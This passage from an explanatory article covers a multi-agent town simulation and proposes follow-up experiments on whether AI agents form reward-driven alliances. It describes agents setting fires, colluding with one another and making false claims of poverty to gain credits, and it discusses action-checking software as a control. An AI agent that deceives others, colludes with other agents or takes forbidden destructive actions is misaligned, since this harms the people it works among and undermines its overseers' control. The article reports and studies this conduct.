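The experimenter could award the bonus to pairs of agents who present their work together. In one version, Flora and Mira would earn six credits each for a joint presentation, while Flora and Lovely would earn two each. The other version would swap the amounts. The experimenter would state the rule in the prompt and give every agent the same goal of finishing with as many credits as possible.

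Crossing the two bonus versions with the original and the plain text gives four conditions. Seventeen runs per condition would be enough to detect a large difference, such as 50% against 90%. That makes 68 fifteen-day runs, which is a lot, but shorter runs might be enough because the worlds had already diverged within the first week and Flora's fires began on day 4. An ally would have to be someone the agent helps more and harms less than the average neighbour. The label "romantic partner" wouldn't count, because the plain-text towns have no such label and agents can assign it without acting on it.

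Another set of runs could branch the town on day 3 and again on day 10, switching the bonus each time, to test whether the partnership stops depending on its reward over time, as collusion did in Cahyono's experiment.

### From the town to the workplace

The town's makers consider it the best way to find out how AI can behave in the real world, according to Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive*. Prasenjit Dey, who heads the company's Indian branch, told Shaastra that businesses will commonly mix agents from different developers, some less well tested than others. He asked how anyone would stop one agent from colluding with another whose weakness it had noticed. In *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society*, Angelo (2026) discusses the results alongside companies that already hand whole business processes to agents, and cites a Deloitte survey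 in which only 21% of companies reported mature governance for agents.

Emergence AI concludes that training alone can't reliably contain such behaviour and calls for formally verified safety architectures. The company builds agent systems for businesses, so it has a commercial interest in the subject. Its more concrete proposal is for software to check each action before carrying it out and refuse forbidden ones. The software would block arson, for example, whether the agent was playing a role or trying to gain credits.

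Outside researchers are more reserved. Adam Binksmith, whose organisation AI Digest runs the AI Village, agrees in Shaastra that long-term behaviour deserves close study now that people are handing whole tasks to AI. But he compares his own project to an ecosystem that an anthropologist might visit. James He, co-founder of Artificial Societies, a company that simulates public opinion, points out that models learn from the internet, where people treat one another very differently from how they do in person. He was talking about simulating humans, but if he is right, feuds in such towns may partly reflect how people quarrel online.

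The choice of models also limits any forecast based on these results. Akkil and colleagues used cheaper models instead of each developer's flagship to reduce the cost of running them continuously for two weeks, and all four were behind the leading models by the end of 2026.

Mira and Flora's alliance would be unlikely to recur in an accounts department, where agents would have no option to start a romance and no tool for setting fires. The false claims of poverty are a more realistic concern. They require only a limited budget and a way to send messages, and agents that share computing resources at work have both.
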